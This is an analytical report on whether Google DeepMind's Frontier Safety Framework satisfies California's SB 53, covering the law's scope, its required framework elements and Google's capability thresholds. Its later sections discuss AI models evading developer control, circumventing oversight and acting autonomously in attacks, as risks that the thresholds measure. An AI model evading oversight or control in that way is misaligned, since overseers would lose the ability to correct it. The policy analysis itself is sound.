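# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as Google's published framework under California's SB 53

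## What does SB 53 require, and does it apply to Google?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. Google already had a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework, from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It describes how Google tests its most advanced models for severe risks and what it does when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. Version 3.1 appeared on 17 April 2026. Before SB 53, no American statute required Google to have such a document or follow it.

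### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. In 2024 the Legislature passed his much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have set up a state board for frontier models, required developers to build in a full shutdown and hire outside auditors, and tied fines to the cost of training. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for a September 2025 hearing, reprints much of his veto message. He faulted SB 1047 for focusing on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

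He then asked the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models for that evidence. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Much of its advice concerned transparency. The group argued that AI companies know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, so the state should make that knowledge public before regulating more closely.

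SB 53 followed part of this advice, and lawmakers kept trimming the bill until its last weeks. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who the law covers; the state's Department of Technology now only recommends changes to the Legislature each year. Despite Newsom's complaint, SB 53 still identifies the models it covers by the amount of computing used to train them, with the same threshold as SB 1047, the bill he vetoed.

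### Models, developers and catastrophic risk

The law's scope depends on a chain of definitions in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added. The chain starts with the foundation model, an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Gemini, Google's main family of models, easily fits this definition.

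A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one elementary calculation. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* compares the total, usually called "compute", to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model, so a model that starts below the threshold can later cross it.

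A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and has used or intends to use the amount of compute that defines one. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share a controller with it.

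Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it or help develop it does not count. Use by the developer's own staff does not count either, because they are not third parties, so the Legislature had to mention internal use separately wherever it wanted to cover it.

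The frameworks have to deal with "catastrophic risk", and here the definition is narrow. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from the way a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model. What the developer does with the model must threaten to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

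- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the enacted text, an incident counts only if it both reaches the casualty or damage threshold and involves one of the three kinds of conduct. Some summaries get this wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty and damage figures and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, any one of which would be enough. On that reading, a model that slipped its developer's control for an hour and hurt nobody would count. Under the enacted text, a model that helps someone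 release a nerve agent that injures 40 people and does little property damage falls short on scale. A thousand separate frauds totaling $2 billion probably fall short too, since no single incident caused the loss. A ruinous attack on a power grid in which a hacker closely directs the model is hard to fit under the second kind of conduct, because a human was supervising.

The law also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. Section 22757.16 adds that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a stock-market crash alone cannot meet the billion-dollar threshold.

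### The ten elements of a framework

Section 22757.12(a) contains the central duty. A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with, and "clearly and conspicuously publish" on its website a framework that applies to its frontier models. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches each of ten matters:

1. Building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework.
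2. Defining the thresholds by which it judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them. The thresholds may come in several tiers.
3. Applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, on the basis of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, as part of any decision to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company.
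5. Using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well the mitigations work.
6. Revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need fresh public disclosures.
7. Securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.
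8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, a defined list of serious events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury.
9. Setting up internal governance that makes sure the company carries these processes out.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches each listed element, but the state sets no capability threshold, names no test and prescribes no level of security. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that frameworks must "include independent assessments", which overstates element 5. The developer has to describe its approach to outside assessment, and the Legislature deleted an audit requirement that would have gone further. The list has force because a company must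 follow the framework it writes, although it chooses its own standards and methods, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. (Singer was also a lead writer of the working group's report.) Under this duty, a vague framework therefore carries less legal risk for a company than a precise one.

Elements 4 and 10 also cover models that the public never sees. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis that the most serious risks may emerge well before a developer releases a model, and that reports published only at release would miss them.

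### The other duties

Besides the framework, SB 53 imposes these duties on a company in Google's position:

- It must review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
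- It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
- It must not silence or punish employees with safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it must give them an anonymous internal channel.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, on pain of a civil penalty.

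Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report, report incidents and comply with most of the whistleblower protections, but they do not have to publish a framework or send summaries to the state.

### Is Google a large frontier developer?

Google clearly exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold. Its parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so dividing the business into subsidiaries would not bring it under the threshold.

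The compute threshold is harder to check, because Google does not appear to have published the total compute used to train any Gemini model. SB 53 requires transparency reports to include details such as a model's release date and supported languages, but not its training compute, and developers do not have to register with the state or declare that they are covered. The Legislature seems to have recognized this problem. It requires the Department of Technology, when making recommendations on the law's definitions, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company or model is covered. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

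Outsiders disagree on whether any model has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings holds that none has, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, had already passed it. Epoch projected that about ten notable models would be above the threshold by 2026 and about thirty by the start of 2027 (ten in its low scenario and eighty in its high one).

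If Brookings were right, no current model would count as a frontier model under SB 53. No company would have to publish a transparency report, and a company would need a framework only if it had begun a training run that it intended to take past the threshold. Google could then treat its Frontier Safety Framework as voluntary, and violating it would carry no penalty under SB 53.

The evidence strongly favors Epoch's position over Brookings's. Three orders of magnitude below 10^26 is 10^23, and by May 2025 Epoch counted at least 324 models that had probably passed that mark. The European Union had set its own threshold for the riskiest models at 10^25, only a factor of ten below California's. In the same paragraph as its claim, Brookings also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, and it names Google DeepMind as one of them. That estimate is consistent with the claim only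 if the law covers every one of those companies because of a training run still under way.

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. They did not name Google, so their report does not prove that a Google model has crossed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Gemini 2.0 as an example of a modern frontier model, but it was using the phrase loosely. Its list also includes DeepSeek's R1, and Singer and Phillips-Robins place DeepSeek's latest models below the threshold. A press release on the California State Senate's website names Google among the developers that had made voluntary safety commitments. This suggests that the bill's backers had Google in mind, which helps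 somewhat in interpreting the law but does not show how many operations Google used to train its models.

The better evidence is indirect. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If that pace held from Grok-3's release until December 2026, the largest run would by then use roughly sixteen times as much compute as Grok-3's, and a developer could use a tenth as much as the leader and still pass 10^26.

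Google also has the hardware to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion useful operations a second, would get there in 29 days. An Nvidia H100 manages about that speed in a well-run training job. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips (TPUs), shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or 20 times the size of that cluster. Many TPUs serve users or outside customers and never train a Gemini model, so the shipments show that Google could train a model at this scale but don't establish that it has.

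A single model trained above the compute threshold makes Google a frontier developer under the statute, and so does a single unfinished run that Google intends to take above it. Google would be outside the law at the end of 2026 only if it had trained every Gemini model with less compute than xAI used almost two years earlier and had no larger run in progress, which is very unlikely. This is still an inference, and only Google can settle it with an actual compute figure.

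SB 53 can apply to Google without applying to every Gemini model, because Google sells Gemini in several sizes and the compute test applies to each model separately. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an August 2026 comparison of frontier-model definitions, the Center for Data Innovation notes that New York's law at first covered distilled models, but that lawmakers removed the provision in March 2026 in favour of California's language. California's definition does not mention distillation. On its plain wording, the compute used for the larger model does not seem to count towards the smaller one, so a small Gemini model could fall outside the act while the flagship falls inside.

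### Which Google company owes the duties

"Google" can mean Alphabet Inc., the listed parent; Google LLC, its main subsidiary; or Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini. The act names none of them, and its duties fall on the person that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The act considers affiliates only when calculating revenue, so owning a developer does not by itself make Alphabet one.

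The statute's text cannot settle which entity trained Gemini, because that is a question of fact. Google DeepMind is the obvious candidate, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* credits Gemini 3 Pro to it, with the United Kingdom as its country. But that research database entry does not establish which company ordered the run or paid for the chips. If Google LLC did so, it may have "initiated" the training, and the wording leaves room for two entities to be frontier developers of the same model. A British address would not obviously exempt Google DeepMind from the law, since the definitions do not require a developer to be based in California. The California Governor's Office (2025) counted Google among the state's companies when it announced the signing. The uncertainty matters little to readers of the framework, since one published document can serve the whole group, but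 it would matter to an Attorney General, who would have to sue the right company.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The Legislature had not amended the framework section by May 2026, when a copy of the code, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), listed only the original act in its history, and no later amendment is known. No federal law has displaced SB 53 either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the executive order of December 2025, the White House framework of March 2026 and the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement of July are not statutes. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

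## Which Google document is the framework, and is it published as the law asks?

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is the only known Google document that fits SB 53's description of a frontier AI framework. Google wrote the first version more than a year and a half before the law took effect. Google does not appear to have said publicly that it relies on the FSF to comply, but a comparison of the two texts suggests that the FSF very probably counts.

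### Four versions

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by an author at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. SB 53 requires a yearly review, and Google has so far revised the document more often than that, at intervals of about seven to nine months. At the end of July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed 3.1 as the newest version on its framework web page, and no later version is known.

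Version 3.0 was in place when the law took effect and for three and a half months afterward. Google had published it a week before Newsom signed SB 53. A framework that predates the law can satisfy it, because the statute specifies what a framework must describe, regardless of when or why the developer wrote it. However, version 3.0 fits two of the ten elements poorly.

Element 9 concerns internal governance, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has no section on it. Element 10 concerns catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Google covered this in part. If a model could greatly speed up or automate AI research, Google had to reduce the risk to an appropriate level before any "large scale internal deployment". But it treated misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, as exploratory. It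 offered capability levels for misalignment "for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for when the risk was acceptable.

The statute requires only a description of an approach, and an exploratory approach counts as one. But if the Attorney General investigated Google's compliance during the first months of 2026, Google would have to defend version 3.0 and could not rely on the fuller text that replaced it. DeepMind's page lists all four versions with their dates, so it is easy to check what Google was promising at any given time.

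### The missing reference to SB 53

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, does not mention SB 53 or California in its text. The only reference to the bill is its number in the web address of a link in the first footnote, where Google lists outside work that informed its own. The link leads to Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 compliance framework and was not in the same footnote in version 3.0.

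DeepMind's web page about the framework does not mention the law either, and Google is not known to have named the FSF as its SB 53 framework anywhere else. This is weak evidence that no such statement exists, because Google publishes many model cards and policy pages, any of which could contain one.

However, SB 53 does not require the label. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Google introduces the FSF as "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". The FSF is clearly the right kind of document, although Google's "severe" risks may not include everything that California calls "catastrophic".

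Some of the new wording in version 3.1 also suggests that Google had regulation in mind. Version 3.0 described security measures against the exfiltration (theft) of model weights. Version 3.1 adds "unauthorized modification", a phrase also used in element 7 of the statute. Google now also asks whether a new version of a model involves a "substantial modification", which is close to "substantially modified" in element 6. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, links recent framework updates, including Google's, to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe. This evidence does not prove that Google made the changes for California, since European rules cover much of the same ground.

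Google would gain little by denying that the FSF is its framework. Google is very probably a large frontier developer, and if so, it has needed a published framework since 1 January 2026. No other candidate is known. A denial would avoid a dispute over whether Google had kept its promises, but it would also amount to admitting that Google had never published a framework.

The law's definition of a framework covers only protocols for catastrophic risk, so Google could argue that its passages on the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs are not part of its legal framework, even though they are in the same PDF. Google has not marked which parts are meant to comply with the law, so a court might have to decide.

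### Publication and redactions

The PDF shows that Google has written a framework, which is the easiest duty to check in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Implementation and compliance happen inside the company, so outsiders can judge them only from what Google reports about particular models or what employees and investigators reveal.

Google also seems to have met the duty to publish. DeepMind's website has a page that explains the framework in a few plain sentences and lists every version, newest first. The PDF is twenty pages long and has a table of contents and a glossary. Section 22757.12 sets no test for "clearly and conspicuously", but a framework with its own page on the developer's site seems conspicuous.

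Neither the page nor the PDF uses the phrase "frontier AI framework" or names the law, so someone looking for the statutory document has to know already that Google calls it the Frontier Safety Framework. The GovAI author notes that version 3.1 is the only version Google published without a press release. Google did mark the post that had announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), as updated on the same day. The lack of publicity is probably not a breach, because the law requires the developer to publish the framework conspicuously but does not require a press release.

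Under subdivision (f), a developer may also redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe in the published version what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The FSF has no marked redactions and no redaction notice. The simplest explanation is that Google wrote in such general terms that it had nothing to remove. For example, the FSF says that Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model may soon reach a dangerous level of ability, but it does not give the scores that would trigger a warning. On a natural reading of subdivision (f), a company that never puts such figures in its framework has not redacted them and does not have to give the public notice.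 The rule is therefore more burdensome for a company that writes a detailed framework and then redacts it than for one that writes in general terms from the start.

The answer would be different if Google had published a shortened version of a longer framework. The statute requires the developer to publish the framework itself, so Google would have to explain the cuts. There is no evidence that Google has shortened its framework for publication, but companies do keep longer versions for European purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, is also the public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A summary may be enough in Europe, but subdivision (a) does not let a developer publish one in place of the framework.

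### Which models the framework covers

SB 53 requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, which the statute defines by a count of computing operations and Google defines by what a model can do. Google's glossary describes frontier models as general models, trained on a large data set, that can perform a wide range of tasks and have "high-impact capabilities". Their general abilities in reasoning and in acting on their own "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google gives no compute figure and does not define "high-impact", and its test depends partly on its own comparison of a model with its other models.

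Suppose Google trains a flagship model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then distils it into a small model, using another 3 × 10^25. If the small model performs nearly as well as the flagship, it is a frontier model under the FSF. It is probably not one under SB 53, because its own training used less than a third of the law's compute threshold. This is legal because a framework may cover more models than it has to.

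Once the flagship is two years old, Google may have far better models, and the flagship might then no longer count as a frontier model under the FSF. It would still be one under SB 53, because the number of operations used to train it cannot fall. If Google substantially modified the model and released it again, the law would still require a framework that applied to it. Google writes that it "may" use its lighter check for capability changes on models that are not at the frontier, but it does not commit to doing so.

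This gap is small in practice. Google would normally have assessed the old flagship when it was new, and a model that newer ones have long surpassed is less likely to introduce a new danger. Google could also close the gap with one sentence, as OpenAI did by writing that its Frontier Governance Framework covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them.

### Standards and best practices

Google has no passage in the FSF on element 1, which concerns national standards, international standards and agreed industry practice. It does refer to outside work, and to some of its own, mostly in footnotes:

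- the British government's guidance on emerging processes for frontier AI safety;
- a web page on frontier AI safety commitments from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models;
- Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages about their own frameworks;
- technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body;
- security levels for protecting model weights from RAND, an American research organisation;
- Google's own Secure AI Framework, its AI Principles and its documentation on infrastructure security;
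- two research papers, which it cites on safeguards and on safety cases.

The FSF cites no standard from NIST, the American government's standards institute, or ISO, the international standards organisation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. OpenAI also aligns its information security programme with four more ISO standards. Google may well follow similar standards elsewhere in the company, but the FSF doesn't mention any.

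RAND's security levels are the closest thing to an external standard in the FSF, but Google makes clear that they are not a standard. Google adopts RAND's goals and principles for each level but not the concrete measures RAND describes. It also quotes RAND's caution that those measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

Google can reasonably claim to have covered industry practice, since it builds the FSF from capability thresholds, early testing and safeguards, as other leading developers do, and cites their work. It addresses national and international standards much less fully. Google could reply that suitable standards for catastrophic AI risk barely exist. Its policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a new oversight organisation, a "FARO", that could promote such standards by building on efforts like the FSF.

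However, general standards for managing risk already exist. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), written by a group that included researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the AI Standards Hub, compared them with AI companies' frameworks six months before version 3.1 appeared. Element 1 requires Google to describe some approach to national and international standards, and the FSF doesn't describe one. Google could probably satisfy the requirement by explaining why it finds none of the existing standards suitable.

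Google also had an example of how to address the law directly in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer. METR names SB 53 in it, quotes element 1 in a footnote and includes a key showing which passages derive from Californian law and which from European rules. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either, but readers can see which requirement each passage is meant to meet. Google could address element 1 in a paragraph.

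### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for legal compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, nearly five months after the law took effect, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

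The argument for two documents is that precise or ambitious promises in a statutory framework carry legal risk. A company can limit its legal framework to what it is sure it can deliver and put its less certain aims in the second document. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that differs from what the law requires. OpenAI also wants its Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophic risk differently there and does not tie the document to a compute threshold.

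Anthropic soon used this freedom, issuing a heavily revised Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new policy no longer implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic defended this change at length, arguing that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks, without explaining why in the policy. If the policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company would have had to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

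The same episode supports the case for a single document. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments. But the law protects only the commitments in a company's statutory framework, and Anthropic had left its Responsible Scaling Policy out of that framework. Google has no such second policy for severe risks. If it wants to drop a risk from the FSF or materially weaken a safeguard in it, it has to explain the change publicly.

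The GovAI author also leans toward one document. The author thinks Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to separate their frameworks and "tentatively" welcomes that Google does not appear to have done the same, adding that the clearer layout of version 3.1 makes it easier to understand how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. With a second document, a reader would have to compare the two and work out which one governed a particular decision.

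When a company uses a single document, the incentive to write vaguely extends to everything it promises. There is little sign so far, though, that SB 53 has made the FSF vaguer. The GovAI author finds the governance section of version 3.1 thin and complains that Google does not say when or how it would involve outside experts. One would expect both faults from a company guarding against legal risk, but Google's language was soft before the law existed. Version 3.0 already relied on "may" and "where appropriate", and version 3.1 is firmer in at least one respect. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions for accepting the risk of a dangerous model with "if, for example", which left Google free to use others, and version 3.1 drops "for example".

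Google could still publish a separate, narrower compliance framework and declare the FSF voluntary, since nothing in section 22757.12 prevents it. That would presumably count as a material modification of its existing framework, so Google would have to publish its reasons.

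## Do Google's capability thresholds cover what California calls catastrophic risk?

Google's thresholds cover most of what California calls catastrophic risk. They match the law closely on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, less closely on cyberattacks and loss of control, and poorly on violent crimes that a model might commit on its own. Google also describes harm as "severe" or "significant" without defining either word, while SB 53 measures it in deaths, injuries and dollars.

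Element 2 of the statute covers both "defining and assessing thresholds", according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Google therefore has to explain what its thresholds are and how it determines whether a model has crossed one.

### How Google draws its lines

Google builds the FSF around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

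A small group that wants to attack a city with a nerve agent has to choose an agent, obtain the ingredients, make the agent and spread it. If the group could do everything except make the agent, a model that could reliably help with that step would be at the CCL, even if it were useless for the rest of the plan.

This method suits SB 53, which also covers only "foreseeable" risks. However, Google considers only the "main" paths and does not publish them. Its CBRN levels refer to "reference scenarios" that do not appear in the FSF. xAI and Meta have published more. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), xAI describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, and Meta gives threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent.

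Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google has so far set TCLs for CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation. It says it may add more as its analysis of threats develops.

Unlike a TCL, an alert threshold is set slightly below a CCL to warn Google that a model might reach the CCL before the next full test. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI author, describes alert thresholds as early-warning indicators and TCLs as capability thresholds in their own right. To use invented scores, suppose that 80 on some set of biology tests marked the CBRN CCL. Google might put the alert threshold at 70, and would then look more closely at the same danger if a model scored 72. The TCL would depend on a separate judgement about whether the model could help with a less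 destructive attack.

Google can move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. It can also adjust the threshold when progress is so fast that the safety margin no longer looks adequate. Outsiders would not see either change, and Google probably would not have to report either as a material modification of its framework.

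To find out how close a model is to a capability threshold, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test for dangerous abilities using its threat scenarios. It tries to test each model as a capable outsider would use it, with extra computing power and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Google says its tests have to be conservative because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk.

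Google makes an exception for AI research. It does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to automate that work, so it may also look at how much its models have sped up its own research. This is sensible evidence, but the FSF does not name a test or a passing score for any level. Readers therefore learn how Google tests its models, but not what result would show that a model had reached a level.

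### The seven levels

Several of the definitions use the word "uplift", which means the extra ability that a person gains from using the model. Version 3.1 contains five CCLs and two TCLs:

- CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL): the model gives people with low to medium resources uplift in Google's reference scenarios, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- CBRN uplift TCL: the model gives the same kind of people uplift in those scenarios, resulting in a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.
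- Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL): the model gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.
- Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory): the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, over the course of their interactions with it, and additional expected harm at severe scale could reasonably result.
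- Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL: the model can discover and use relevant details of the setting in which it runs, and can get around basic oversight, to the point where Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without additional safeguards.
- Machine learning R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL): people have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
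- Machine learning R&D automation level 1 (CCL): the model can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost.

For the misuse levels (CBRN, cyber and manipulation), Google compares the harm with a baseline without generative AI. This fits well with SB 53's exclusion for information that is available elsewhere. Under both texts, information doesn't count against a model if people could already find it in a source such as a library, but it can count if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. Google does consider rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

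The two CCLs for AI research raise other problems. A model reaches the acceleration level only once AI progress has already sped up, so a new model cannot be at that level on the day its training ends. Google's alert thresholds may give it earlier warning, but the level itself is defined by an effect, while element 2 concerns capabilities that "could pose" a risk. The phrase "substantially accelerating" is also open to interpretation. One of OpenAI's thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is more exact. It requires an improvement equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

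The automation level is clearer, though "any team" could mean every team or at least one. The level also includes a condition on cost, so a model that could do all the work of Google's researchers at ten times the price would not have reached it, even though Google could afford to use the model for its most important projects.

### How the levels match the statute

SB 53 lists three kinds of conduct that can make an incident catastrophic. The second includes several crimes, which the table lists separately because Google treats them differently.

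| Conduct in SB 53 | Nearest level in the FSF | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | CBRN CCL and TCL | Close, but the levels consider only people with low to medium resources |
| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Cyber CCL | Partial: the level measures help to attackers, and there is no TCL |
| Extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight | Cyber CCL if the model hacks; manipulation CCL if it deceives or threatens people | Partial |
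| Murder or assault without meaningful human oversight | None; the Stealth TCL comes nearest | Very weak |
| Evading the control of the developer or user | Stealth TCL, then the two machine learning R&D CCLs | Partial: no CCL deals with evasion directly |
| No equivalent | Most of what the manipulation CCL covers | Google goes further than the law |

Google's CBRN levels are slightly narrower than SB 53's definition. SB 53 refers to expert-level assistance without specifying who receives it, so help to a wealthy terrorist organisation or a foreign state's weapons programme could count. Google's definitions leave out such well-resourced actors. People who lack experts of their own would probably gain the most uplift, and a model that could help a state's scientists would probably help amateurs as well. But a model might be good at solving one difficult problem for a professional laboratory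 and poor at guiding a beginner through the whole process. SB 53 could cover that model, while neither of Google's CBRN levels would.

### Cyberattacks and other crimes

Google's cyber level concerns help to human attackers, while SB 53 concerns attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. If a criminal gang uses a model as an assistant and directs every step of an attack, the gang gains uplift, so the attack is relevant to Google's cyber level. It probably falls outside SB 53, because people are supervising the model. If the gang picks a target and leaves the model to carry out the attack alone, both texts apply. If a model attacks a network that nobody asked it to attack, SB 53 still applies, but there is no threat actor, so the attack doesn't fit Google's definition of misuse as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm.

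The mismatch probably matters little for the threshold itself. A CCL measures ability, and a model that can carry out a high-impact attack alone would almost certainly be useful to a criminal too. Google's tests should therefore detect such a model whether the danger comes from a person or from the model itself. The mismatch matters more for the safeguards. Several that Google lists for misuse, such as verifying users and moderating accounts, restrain people and would do little to stop a model that acts on its own.

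Google's cyber level would also cover a model that can steal money by hacking, and its manipulation level might cover one that can trick or threaten people into handing money over. No level addresses physical violence, although the statute includes murder and assault. If a model that controlled machinery killed people without orders, the nearest match would be the Stealth TCL, which measures how well a model can escape oversight.

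Google could argue that a model acting alone would need a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control to kill more than 50 people at once, and that its capability levels already cover these routes. This argument is plausible, but it does not appear in the FSF. Stelling and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older version of the framework. They gave Google 75% for covering the main risks in the research literature, the joint highest score among twelve companies, but only 10% for justifying its decision to leave out other risks.

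Google's manipulation level, by contrast, covers harms well beyond those in the law. A model that helped someone mislead millions of voters could meet the threshold without doing anything on California's list. Google calls research on manipulation "nascent" and warns that the level may change substantially.

### Evading control

The Stealth TCL appears to match the statute's words about a model that evades control. Google looks at whether a model understands its situation and can get around oversight, which are the abilities it would need to escape. The test is also cautious, because a model meets it if Google cannot rule out that the model would undermine human control.

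However, the definition is hard to apply. The GovAI author calls it "notably vague", says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the level, and thinks this is arguably the most important TCL to get right. If a company decides for itself what it can rule out and does not describe the tests, it may make incautious decisions even under a cautious definition.

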